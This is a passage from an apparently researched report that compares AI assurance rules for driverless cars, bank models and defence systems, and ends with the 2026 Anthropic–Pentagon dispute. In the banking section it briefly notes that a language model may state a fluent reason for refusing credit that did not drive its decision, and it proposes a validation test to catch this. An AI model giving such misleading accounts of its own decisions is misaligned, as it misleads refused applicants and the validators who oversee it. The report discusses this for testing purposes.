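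The company has an interest in the result, though it publishes the data and methods for others to check. Its injury benchmark includes an upward adjustment for unreported crashes, without which the 82% would be about 74%. It counts a serious injury only once it has the police report, so some recent cases may be missing. The comparison also leaves out motorways and combines many versions of the software.

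Waymo's total is almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but it doesn't show whether the company's vehicles are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. The company publishes no separate figure for fatal crashes and says it has too few miles for a statistically significant one. At the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, a fleet would be in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Even if Waymo's vehicles had been in only two, chance could still explain the difference.

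Waymo reports 7 pedestrian injury crashes, where its benchmark predicts 93. Neither source gives a rate for pedestrians at night. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, against 27% for human drivers, but nobody outside the company knows what share of its miles were in the dark, which a safety case for unlit roads would need to include.

Teoh and colleagues also warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The results apply to only one company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that nobody can calculate other companies' crash rates, because they don't publish their mileage.

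### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, under which authorities approve vehicles before sale, and a Global Technical Regulation, which countries may write into their own law. Neither covers systems that only assist a driver.

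GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the technical regulation. A manufacturer must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and write a safety case showing that the automated driving system can handle the whole driving task. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on their safety. Draft guidance covers how to show that a simulation is credible, and the January draft also required vehicles to record safety data.

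The rules set no single crash rate. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the alternative to a "bright-line performance metric". According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This is reasonable, because no authority could wait for 275 million miles of driving before each approval. But it gives a lot of power to whoever judges the safety case, and two authorities could reach different verdicts on the same car. The international motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

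### Generic duties in a car without a driver

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and robustness, but is no more specific about numbers than the UN rules. Most of the Act's duties don't apply to vehicles directly, but they are a good example of generic requirements. The vehicle documents add a way to get from a possible injury to a requirement for a particular part, and then to evidence that the part meets it.

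Accuracy alone would be as poor a guide to safety here as in medicine. Suppose two detectors are each correct on 99% of the camera frames that contain a pedestrian. The first misses one frame in every hundred, which hardly matters because it detects the same person again a tenth of a second later. The second detects 99 out of 100 pedestrians every time but never detects the other one, so only the second detector is likely to cause a death.

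If human oversight means a person watching the system and stepping in, it suits a driverless car poorly. At 40 mph a car covers about 18 metres a second, so it travels about 36 metres while a remote operator takes two seconds to understand the situation. Remote staff can still help a car that has stopped and can't work out how to proceed, and Waymo uses them to give its cars extra information in unusual situations. But the car has to be able to stop safely for sudden hazards without their help.

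Explanations have a similar timing problem. A passenger can't use an explanation of why the car is about to brake, and a pedestrian will never see it. Engineers and crash investigators do need to know what the sensors detected and how the software classified it, as the Tempe investigation showed, so recorded data meets most of the need for explanations. Oversight also works better at fleet level. If the number of missed pedestrians on unlit roads starts to rise, someone needs the authority to take the cars off those roads the same night.

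## Banking: independent validation, and the models it leaves out

US bank supervisors have asked since 2011 for people with that kind of authority over a bank's models. In April of that year, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on *model risk management*, known as SR 11-7. Its main idea was that experts who had not built a model should examine it critically and have enough influence to get it changed. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps this idea but excludes generative AI and AI agents, both of which the bank in the opening case wants to use.

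### One model at two banks

The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from models. Part of it is a model's *inherent risk*, which rises with the model's complexity, the number of its assumptions and the weakness of its data. *Exposure* is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio involved. *Purpose* is what the bank uses the model for. Models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risks generally count as riskier. Exposure and purpose together determine the model's *materiality*, and more material models call for more rigorous oversight.

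Suppose two banks, each with $50 billion in assets, buy the same model, which estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The first bank uses it to approve or refuse personal loans and to decide how much to set aside for losses. The second uses it only to choose which applications its loan officers read first, and the officers make their own decisions. Both banks lose 60% of the value of a loan that defaults.

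| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | Same model, same assumptions | The same, if its borrowers resemble those in the training data |
| Exposure | $8 billion of loans | $200 million of loans, and only indirectly |
| Purpose | Loan decisions and loss reserves | Sorting a queue |
| Unexpected losses if the model predicts 3% defaults and 4% occur | $48 million a year | $1.2 million a year, even if officers followed the model blindly |
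| Materiality | High | Low |

The first bank has good reason to test the model thoroughly. The second could keep it on a list, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more important. If the second bank later let the model refuse applicants automatically, the bank's model risk would rise even though the model had not changed. The agencies advise further analysis whenever a bank extends a model beyond its original use.

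This resembles the intended purpose of a medical device, but the bank rates its own model. For an ordinary credit model, no outside reviewer has to accept the rating before the bank starts lending, though examiners may look at it afterwards.

### How validators check a model

The people who check a model provide what the agencies call *effective challenge*. They need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Their work starts during development and continues as long as the bank uses the model. The formal evaluation, called validation, has three parts.

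To assess **conceptual soundness**, validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. For the credit model, they might ask whether data on loans made when unemployment was low can predict defaults in a recession. Where the theory behind a model is hard to evaluate, the agencies suggest measures of interpretability or a comparison with other models.

**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's outputs with what happened. Suppose the first bank has 2,000 borrowers to whom the model gave a 3% chance of default, so it expects 60 defaults, and 84 occur. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be about 7.6, and a result this high, more than three standard deviations above the expected number, would be very unlikely to be chance. Defaults aren't fully independent, though, since one factory closure can cause many of them. A bank with only 200 such borrowers would expect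 6 defaults and could easily get 8 or 9 by chance, so it would learn much less from the same default rate.

A bank also never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a credit model that is too harsh on some group can look accurate for years.

**Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may redevelop it or apply an "overlay". In banking, that word means an adjustment to a model's output, such as adding a percentage point to every predicted default rate, not a set of controls.

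The 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, is looser than its predecessor, SR 11-7. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, and generally for validation by people who were not responsible for developing or using it. Under SR 26-2 the timing varies with the model, and the agencies write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. This is partly sensible, because a separate department can still do poor work, but rigour is harder for an examiner to judge than whether the validator reports to the developer's boss, which can be checked quite easily.

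The agencies normally expect validation before a model's first use. If urgent business needs make that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use.

### What footnote 3 leaves out

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't count. Footnote 3 also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI stays in scope, so the credit model is covered even if it uses machine learning.

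Despite the footnote, banks still need safeguards when they use a language model. Each bank's existing risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool outside the guidance. But SR 26-2 doesn't help a bank decide whether, for example, an agent that sends payments needs independent validation.

The boundary is also hard to maintain. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read applicants' payslips and passes the income figures to an ordinary credit model. Only the credit model is in scope, but input quality is part of its inherent risk, so its validators would still have to test the language model's readings. Otherwise, they could approve a sound credit model that was working from wrong incomes.

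Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This follows the position they adopted in 2021 that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore can't criticise the first bank merely for skipping outcomes analysis, but could act if skipping it made the bank's lending unsafe.

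### The case for the exclusion, and against it

The supervisors' stated reason is that progress is too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reports this position and argues that banks remain responsible. The wider aim of the April revision was to cut unnecessary burden and focus examinations on risk, according to the OCC's news release (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has also argued for lighter regulation of low-risk uses, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman*.

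RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) objects that the agencies removed this technology from the rulebook just as banks were building it into lending, trading and risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) similarly complains that bankers themselves have to sort out the problems of AI agents. It also cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but this adds little because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021.

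The critics seem to have the better argument. Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests, but SR 26-2 prescribes almost none. Its advice is to state the model's purpose, have an independent expert look for faults, compare the outputs with reality and keep monitoring the model. None of this is likely to go out of date when a new language model comes out. The best defence of the exclusion is probably that examiners used to the old guidance might have demanded a full validation of every tool that summarises emails, but the agencies already let a bank classify such a tool as immaterial.

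According to RealClearMarkets, the agencies promised to ask the public for information on AI governance but gave no date. The request had apparently not appeared by November. In September, PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) still described a gap in federal guidance, and the Reuters report on the OCC's November framework does not mention the request.

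### Examiners ask about it anyway

The guidance did not cover generative AI, but examiners still asked banks about it. In June 2026, Tolomia (2026) wrote in Quartz, citing Reuters, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine bank examination. They were asking about its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, mainly to gather facts, and had not required particular practices.

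State regulators went further in September, when their umbrella group published a playbook for examining AI, including generative AI. It contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them far below the $30 billion in assets at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant, so the playbook covers banks and technologies that the federal guidance mostly leaves out. By mid-November, the states were making AI part of routine supervision for banks and other financial companies, with expectations about how firms document its use (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*).

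Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners can use some existing tools to check that these systems operate safely. But state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal approach of leaving AI agents out, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

### Inside the OCC's framework

The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 fills part of the gap. The OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic AI, since the April guidance already covers the rest. It has sixteen components, an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers, and a glossary. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and a person reviewed and approved the text.

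Morrison Foerster summarises most of the components. Five of them show how much is specific to banks:

| Component | What an examiner may consider | Generic or specific to banks |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and permitted use | A record of what the system may do, which data it may use, who may start it, and when a person should review or suspend it | Generic, and close to NIST's map function |
| Risk classification | The consequences of a mistake, whether the bank can reverse it, and the system's autonomy and permissions | Generic, apart from financial impact |
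| Human control | Approval before each action, or monitoring by someone who can intervene in time | Generic, and close to Article 14 of the AI Act |
| Model risk extensions | Validation adapted to models that give varying answers, change often or come from a supplier | Specific to banks |
| Testing | More rigorous and independent tests for more material uses | Generic, with a banking measure of importance |

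The privacy, data governance and cybersecurity components would suit a hospital with almost no changes. The main banking contribution is to connect AI to work banks already do, including internal audit and independent challenge. The resilience component also covers outside AI agents that deal with the bank through its own channels, such as a customer's assistant that logs in to move money. Few generic frameworks would lead a company to consider such agents.

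The OCC uses "may" and "could" almost throughout its framework. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks don't have to use the framework to assess themselves. But Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely even though it isn't binding. This makes sense, because a bank that knows what guidance its examiner has read will prepare for the questions it raises.

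The bank in the opening case would have to use these considerations to set its own limits. Suppose its agent sends 50,000 payments a day. If a person can check one a minute, approving them all would take about 104 people working eight-hour days. If only 2% of the payments exceed $10,000, two people could approve nearly all of those. The agent would then send the other 49,000 without approval, and 200 wrong payments of $5,000 each would cost $1 million. So the bank would also need a daily cap on the total amount, enforced by ordinary software, and someone who watches for unusual patterns and has the power to stop the agent.

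The bank also needs a target error rate for testing. To show with 95% confidence that the agent gets fewer than one payment in 10,000 wrong, the bank would need about 30,000 realistic test payments with no errors. At that rate, the agent could still send five wrong payments a day. A major update would restart the count, as it would for a driverless car. The OCC lists the right factors for these decisions, but the bank has to decide how many wrong payments it can accept.

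### Britain and Singapore

Other supervisors include this technology. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published its principles for model risk management, SS1/23, in 2023. They took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The UK definition of a model is much like the US one, except that both inputs and outputs can be qualitative. A language model that writes a summary of a borrower's finances can therefore count as a model in the UK, whereas its output would fit the US definition poorly even without footnote 3.

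SS1/23 also keeps independent validation as one of its five principles, and asks banks to consider applying some of the same controls to complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions. This matters for AI agents because some of the riskiest may follow simple rules. The OCC's example of a risky system, a rules-based agent that can start transactions, would fall outside SR 26-2 both because it follows fixed rules and because it is an agent.

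SS1/23 doesn't address generative AI by name, so British banks still have to work out what validating a chatbot involves. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines that explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents and would apply to all financial institutions. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. The proposal shows that a supervisor can cover a fast-changing technology without prescribing detailed tests for it.

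### Different meanings of "model" and "risk"

A bank that follows both SR 26-2 and a generic AI framework will need two inventories. The model inventory will include option-pricing formulas, which usually aren't AI, and the AI inventory will include customer chatbots, which SR 26-2 doesn't cover. Credit-scoring models based on machine learning belong in both. If the team responsible for AI works only from the model inventory, it will miss the chatbots and spend time on the formulas.

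A more serious conflict is over what counts as risk. SR 26-2 covers adverse financial consequences, while NIST's framework and the AI Act also cover harm to individuals and society. Suppose the credit model wrongly refuses 500 recent immigrants who would have repaid loans of $10,000 each. If the bank would have made $400 on each loan, it loses $200,000 in profit. That hardly matters to a bank with $50 billion in assets, but 500 people have been denied credit they should have received, perhaps for a car they needed to get to work.

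SR 11-7's broader definition covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. Under the narrower definition, a bank could give a low rating and a light validation to a model that does considerable harm to applicants. Discrimination would still be illegal, since fair lending law applies whatever the model risk rating. The simplest remedy is to rate harm to customers separately and let the higher of the two ratings determine how thoroughly the bank tests the model.

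### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is much older than the AI frameworks, also requires US lenders to give refused applicants the specific reasons for the refusal or tell them how to ask for those reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

The official commentary on the rules suggests a way to find the reasons in a points-based model. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Here is an invented case with a pass mark of 215:

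| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 20 | 45 | −25 |
| Use of existing credit limits | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| Payment history | 90 | 80 | +10 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | −40 |

The main reasons are the applicant's time in the job and use of existing credit. The applicant can check both for mistakes and perhaps change them.

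A general duty of transparency may produce nothing like this. A bank could have the instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act requires and still be unable to say why it refused a particular person. Article 86 comes closer. It gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but they have to ask for it, and the explanation doesn't have to list the factors that counted most.

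More complex models make the American duty harder to meet. Consumer Reports' *Key Actions State Financial Regulators Can Take to Promote Responsible Use* (2025) notes that machine learning lets lenders use alternative and unstructured data. When factors interact, the lender can no longer read off each factor's points, and different attribution methods can rank the factors differently.

A language model can also write a fluent reason that had little to do with its decision. A lender's stated reasons must describe the factors it actually considered. A validator could test this by changing the stated factor and running the application again. If the model gives short job tenure as the reason for a refusal, but still refuses the same application when the tenure is changed to ten years, the stated reason may well be wrong.

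### What suppliers don't tell validators

Validators need to know how a model works, but suppliers often prefer to keep that secret. The agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that a bank might not receive a supplier's code, data or methodology. They still advise the bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and to monitor whether it remains accurate and fit for its purpose. An outside party may do the validation, which could help if the supplier will show confidential material to one trusted reviewer but not to every customer.

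With an ordinary credit model, a bank can make up for much of the missing information. It can run the model on several years of its own past loans, compare the predictions with the actual defaults, and see whether a simpler model does as well.

This is harder with a general-purpose language model. If a validator tests it on published fraud cases, the answers may have been in its training data, and the validator can't rule that out without access to that data. Cases from the bank's own unpublished records would be a better test. Like a device manufacturer, the bank would also need the supplier to keep the version fixed, or at least to give notice of changes.

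The supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't fill these gaps, and most banks have little power to make a large AI developer disclose more. But a bank's validators have some control over how the bank uses the model. If the supplier won't explain how it tests updates, a validator could reasonably approve the model for drafting letters but not for sending payments.

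## Defence: lawful use, command responsibility and secret evidence

Of the four buyers in the opening case, only the defence ministry may be able to avoid the AI Act altogether, because Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, describes this as excluding defence entirely. That is right for a system that only an army uses, but too broad for many suppliers. A company that sells the same product to armies and airports still has to meet the Act's requirements for its sales to airports. If an army lends its system to the police, the police have to make sure it complies.

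Sector rules add to the generic law for a medical device or a credit model, but in defence they replace it. If a ministry's own directive leaves something out, no general AI law covers it. Much the same is true for American and British forces, because neither country has an equivalent of the EU's AI Act.

The law of war still applies. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain has ratified the protocol. The United States has not, but its own policy requires a legal review of new weapons.

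Both countries also choose to borrow from generic frameworks. US forces borrow mostly security requirements. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's language model Claude was cleared for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025 through FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. FedRAMP takes its requirements from the same NIST control catalogue as the overlays described earlier.

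The Pentagon has moved away from the generic frameworks on AI ethics. Its 2023 toolkit for responsible AI drew on NIST's AI framework, but in January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "responsible AI". Lawfare quotes "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely" as a core part of the new definition.

### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, is the ministry's main directive on AI. It requires teams that develop or use AI to comply with national and international law and to follow five principles that a hospital could adopt unchanged: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists these principles and the directive's other topics, including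 ethics governance, quality, safety, security and assurance.

The specifically military part of these requirements is who is accountable for meeting them. Each major organisation in the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. A project team therefore has to satisfy a named senior person, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation decide how to assign the role.

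JSP 936 is less definite about how much evidence is enough. It requires teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which leaves the interval open, much as a blank in a NIST control does. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use because the data shift and adversaries adapt. It also points out that the ministry still buys AI through a process built for physical equipment. A team that treats acceptance as the end of testing, as it might for a truck, could easily miss a failure that appears in use.

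PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a paper that found eight areas of difficulty in applying the directive to realistic scenarios, including managing evidence and the way people work with AI. The paper describes JSP 936 as a sound foundation for governance but recommends better methods, guidance and skills, which the generic frameworks also need.

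### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) covers a narrower subject in more detail. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve every shot. A ship's defences may have only seconds to stop a missile, so the human judgment may consist of deciding when to switch them on, in which area and against which targets.

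An autonomous weapon normally goes through these steps:

1. Before formal development, senior officials check that the design allows for human judgment, that there are plans for adequate testing, and that lawyers have made a preliminary review.
2. Developers and testers check the hardware and software and then test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt. The weapon has to stay within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator.
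3. Before the armed forces field the weapon, senior officials review it again, with the test results and a full legal review.
4. If the weapon later changes, including through machine learning, it needs further testing.

Some weapons, such as supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden missile attacks, don't need the senior review. The deputy secretary can also waive it when the military need is urgent. A weapon might therefore reach the field with less test evidence than usual, but the deputy secretary can't waive the legal review.

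Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the current version had added ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group, but no major new limits on development. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and yearly reviews after that. The update may already have changed some of the steps.

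The directive also excludes some systems, including unarmed platforms and autonomous cyber capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The ministry in the opening case might use its language model to summarise intelligence reports. The model isn't a weapon, so the directive wouldn't apply even if a commander ordered an attack based on a summary.

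CSIS would close this gap by treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing definitions instead, because people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS has the better case on substance, since a wrong summary can get people killed just as a wrong target lock can. But if every spreadsheet used in planning an attack counted as part of a weapon, senior reviewers would soon have no time for the dangerous systems. A workable rule might cover software that recommends a particular target or ranks several.

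### Combat tests and the 2026 defence act

US law has long distinguished tests by engineers from *operational tests*, which it defines as field tests under realistic combat conditions with typical military users. A major weapons programme can't go into full production without an operational test. A Pentagon manual of December 2024 applies operational testing to AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

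Neither Article 15 of the AI Act nor NIST's measure function requires testing with typical users in this way. This matters because a developer's own staff know what the system does badly and avoid it without thinking, which a sergeant who has slept for three hours won't do.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a way to organise the results for defence. A team prepares an assurance plan, establishes assurance before the system enters service, and maintains it during use. Each piece of evidence, from the origin of the training data to security test reports, supports an explicit claim about the system. This approach resembles the safety case that carmakers write for driverless cars.

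Congress has ordered more uniform rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025:

| Section | What the Pentagon has to do | Due |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide security policy for AI and report on threats and safeguards | Policy by mid-June 2026, report by 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write a security framework for the AI it buys and put it into contract rules | After the framework is complete |
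| 1532 | Keep out certain Chinese and Russian AI, including DeepSeek | – |
| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models and write an assessment framework | Team by June 2026, framework by June 2027 |

Section 1513 will probably affect suppliers most. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that the section's framework will become part of the defence procurement regulations and of CMMC, the scheme for assessing contractors' cybersecurity. An AI company could then lose a contract for lacking a control that a civilian customer would treat as optional. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* notes that the Pentagon has to weigh costs against benefits when it tailors the requirements.

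Section 1533 deals more directly with whether a model works. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says the assessment framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles. But Lawfare suggests that the Pentagon's emphasis on speed may lead it to implement the framework with less concern for safety than the wording implies. The framework isn't due until June 2027, so for now each programme has to set most of its own pass marks.

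### One intelligence summary, two sets of evidence

Suppose a headquarters uses a language model to turn about 200 field reports into a one-page summary for the commander. An assessor using a generic framework and a defence authority would ask similar questions about it but accept different answers.

| Question | Evidence that could satisfy a generic framework | What a defence authority would also want |
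|---|---|---|
| Is the summary accurate? | An error rate on a fixed set of documents, within a limit the organisation chose | Results on real reports, with separate counts of lost caveats and of one source mistaken for several |
| Can someone deceive the system? | Tests against known kinds of attack | Exercises in which a skilled opponent sees what worked and tries again |
| Does a person check it? | A named reviewer with the power to reject a summary | Proof that tired staff catch errors under time pressure |
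| Does it keep working? | Monitoring for changes in performance | Trials with missing reports and broken communications, and practice in working without the system |
| Is the use lawful? | A register of the laws that apply | Legal advice on how summaries may inform a decision to attack |

How many serious errors go undetected depends on both the model and the reviewers. If staff use the model to produce 40 summaries a day and 2% contain a serious error, that is an average of 0.8 faulty summaries a day. Reviewers who catch 90% of them miss one about every twelve days. If they catch only 60% during a battle, they miss one about every three days.

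Test averages can also mislead when an opponent adapts. Suppose testers try ten kinds of deception, and the system detects nine of them 98% of the time and the tenth 30% of the time. The average is 91%, but an enemy who discovers the tenth kind will use it every time, so the figure that matters is 30%. Patients don't choose the symptoms that a triage tool handles worst, so a test average is much more useful to a hospital than to an army.

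Under Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. A commander can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent crimes by subordinates. Nobody can discipline a language model as they would a subordinate, so the people who approved it and relied on it have to answer for what follows. They can do so only if they know what the summary was based on. The summary should therefore link each statement to the original reports, and the headquarters should record what the commander saw and when. An ordinary event log might show that the software ran but not which reports the summary drew on or what the commander saw.

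### When harm is the purpose

The principle of "bias and harm mitigation" can't be applied literally to a missile, which is designed to cause harm. Directive 3000.09 avoids this problem by focusing on *unintended engagements*, which means force against people or objects that commanders and operators didn't intend to attack, including unacceptable harm to civilians nearby. The law of war likewise forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

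A defence team that uses a generic risk register should state whose harm it is counting, because wounding enemy soldiers may be intended, while wounding civilians or friendly troops is not. The team also can't assume that doing nothing is safe. A payment agent can usually stop when a case is uncertain, which delays the payment. But if an air defence system stops, an incoming missile may kill the people the system was protecting.

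Redefining harm in this way has a drawback, because it makes the assessment depend on the commander's intention. If the commander picks the wrong building, a weapon that hits it precisely has performed as intended. Weapon tests won't reveal that mistake, so the legal and command checks have to catch it.

### Evidence that few people can see

Generic frameworks rely heavily on disclosure. The AI Act, for instance, requires suppliers of many high-risk systems to register them in an EU database. A defence ministry that published its test results would show its enemies which deceptions work against its systems, so some secrecy is unavoidable.

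The secrecy extends beyond test results. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide for British defence teams. In the United States, the news site The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. Biddle (2026) reported on those records in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

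Another lawsuit produced an unusually clear public account of how the Pentagon tests a language model. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests, and it can't see the military's prompts afterwards.

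This arrangement is good for independence, but it weakens the feedback that generic frameworks assume. A developer that can't see failures can fix only those the customer reports. A draft of the next defence act published by the House Armed Services Committee contains a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which could help if developers with security clearance receive the reports. Ministries could also publish their test methods and name the officials who approve systems, while keeping the test results secret. Independent assessors with clearance could check those results.

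### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier's usage policy may forbid a use that a ministry considers lawful. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began this way.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for them allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, among other uses, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had asked in autumn 2025 for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

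Anthropic's argument was partly about reliability and partly about values. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". He told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowledge of how the models fail, not from second-guessing its operations. He also wrote that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases, and argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. In a public reply to Hegseth, Anthropic said that no punishment would change its position on either use.

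The Pentagon's argument was about authority over military operations. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and accused the company of seeking a veto over those operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and that it had asked for a role in approving operational decisions. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", in a post quoted by MeriTalk.

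On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. He had announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, but Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, replied that the formal letter applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

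The courts have so far reached opposite results. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that the designation under the first statute was illegal. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and offered nothing to rebut evidence that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model the Pentagon has deployed.

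On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request still seemed to be pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The exclusion stands unless the court changes the result.

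Much of the argument confused whether a use of Claude is lawful with whether Claude is reliable enough for it, though the two questions need different evidence. Government lawyers can judge lawfulness. Reliability is a factual question, on which the developer knows more about the model and the Pentagon knows more about the mission. An "all lawful uses" clause wouldn't settle the question of reliability, because Directive 3000.09 would still require tests of an autonomous weapon built on Claude. No test result could resolve the objection to surveillance, which was largely about what the law permits.

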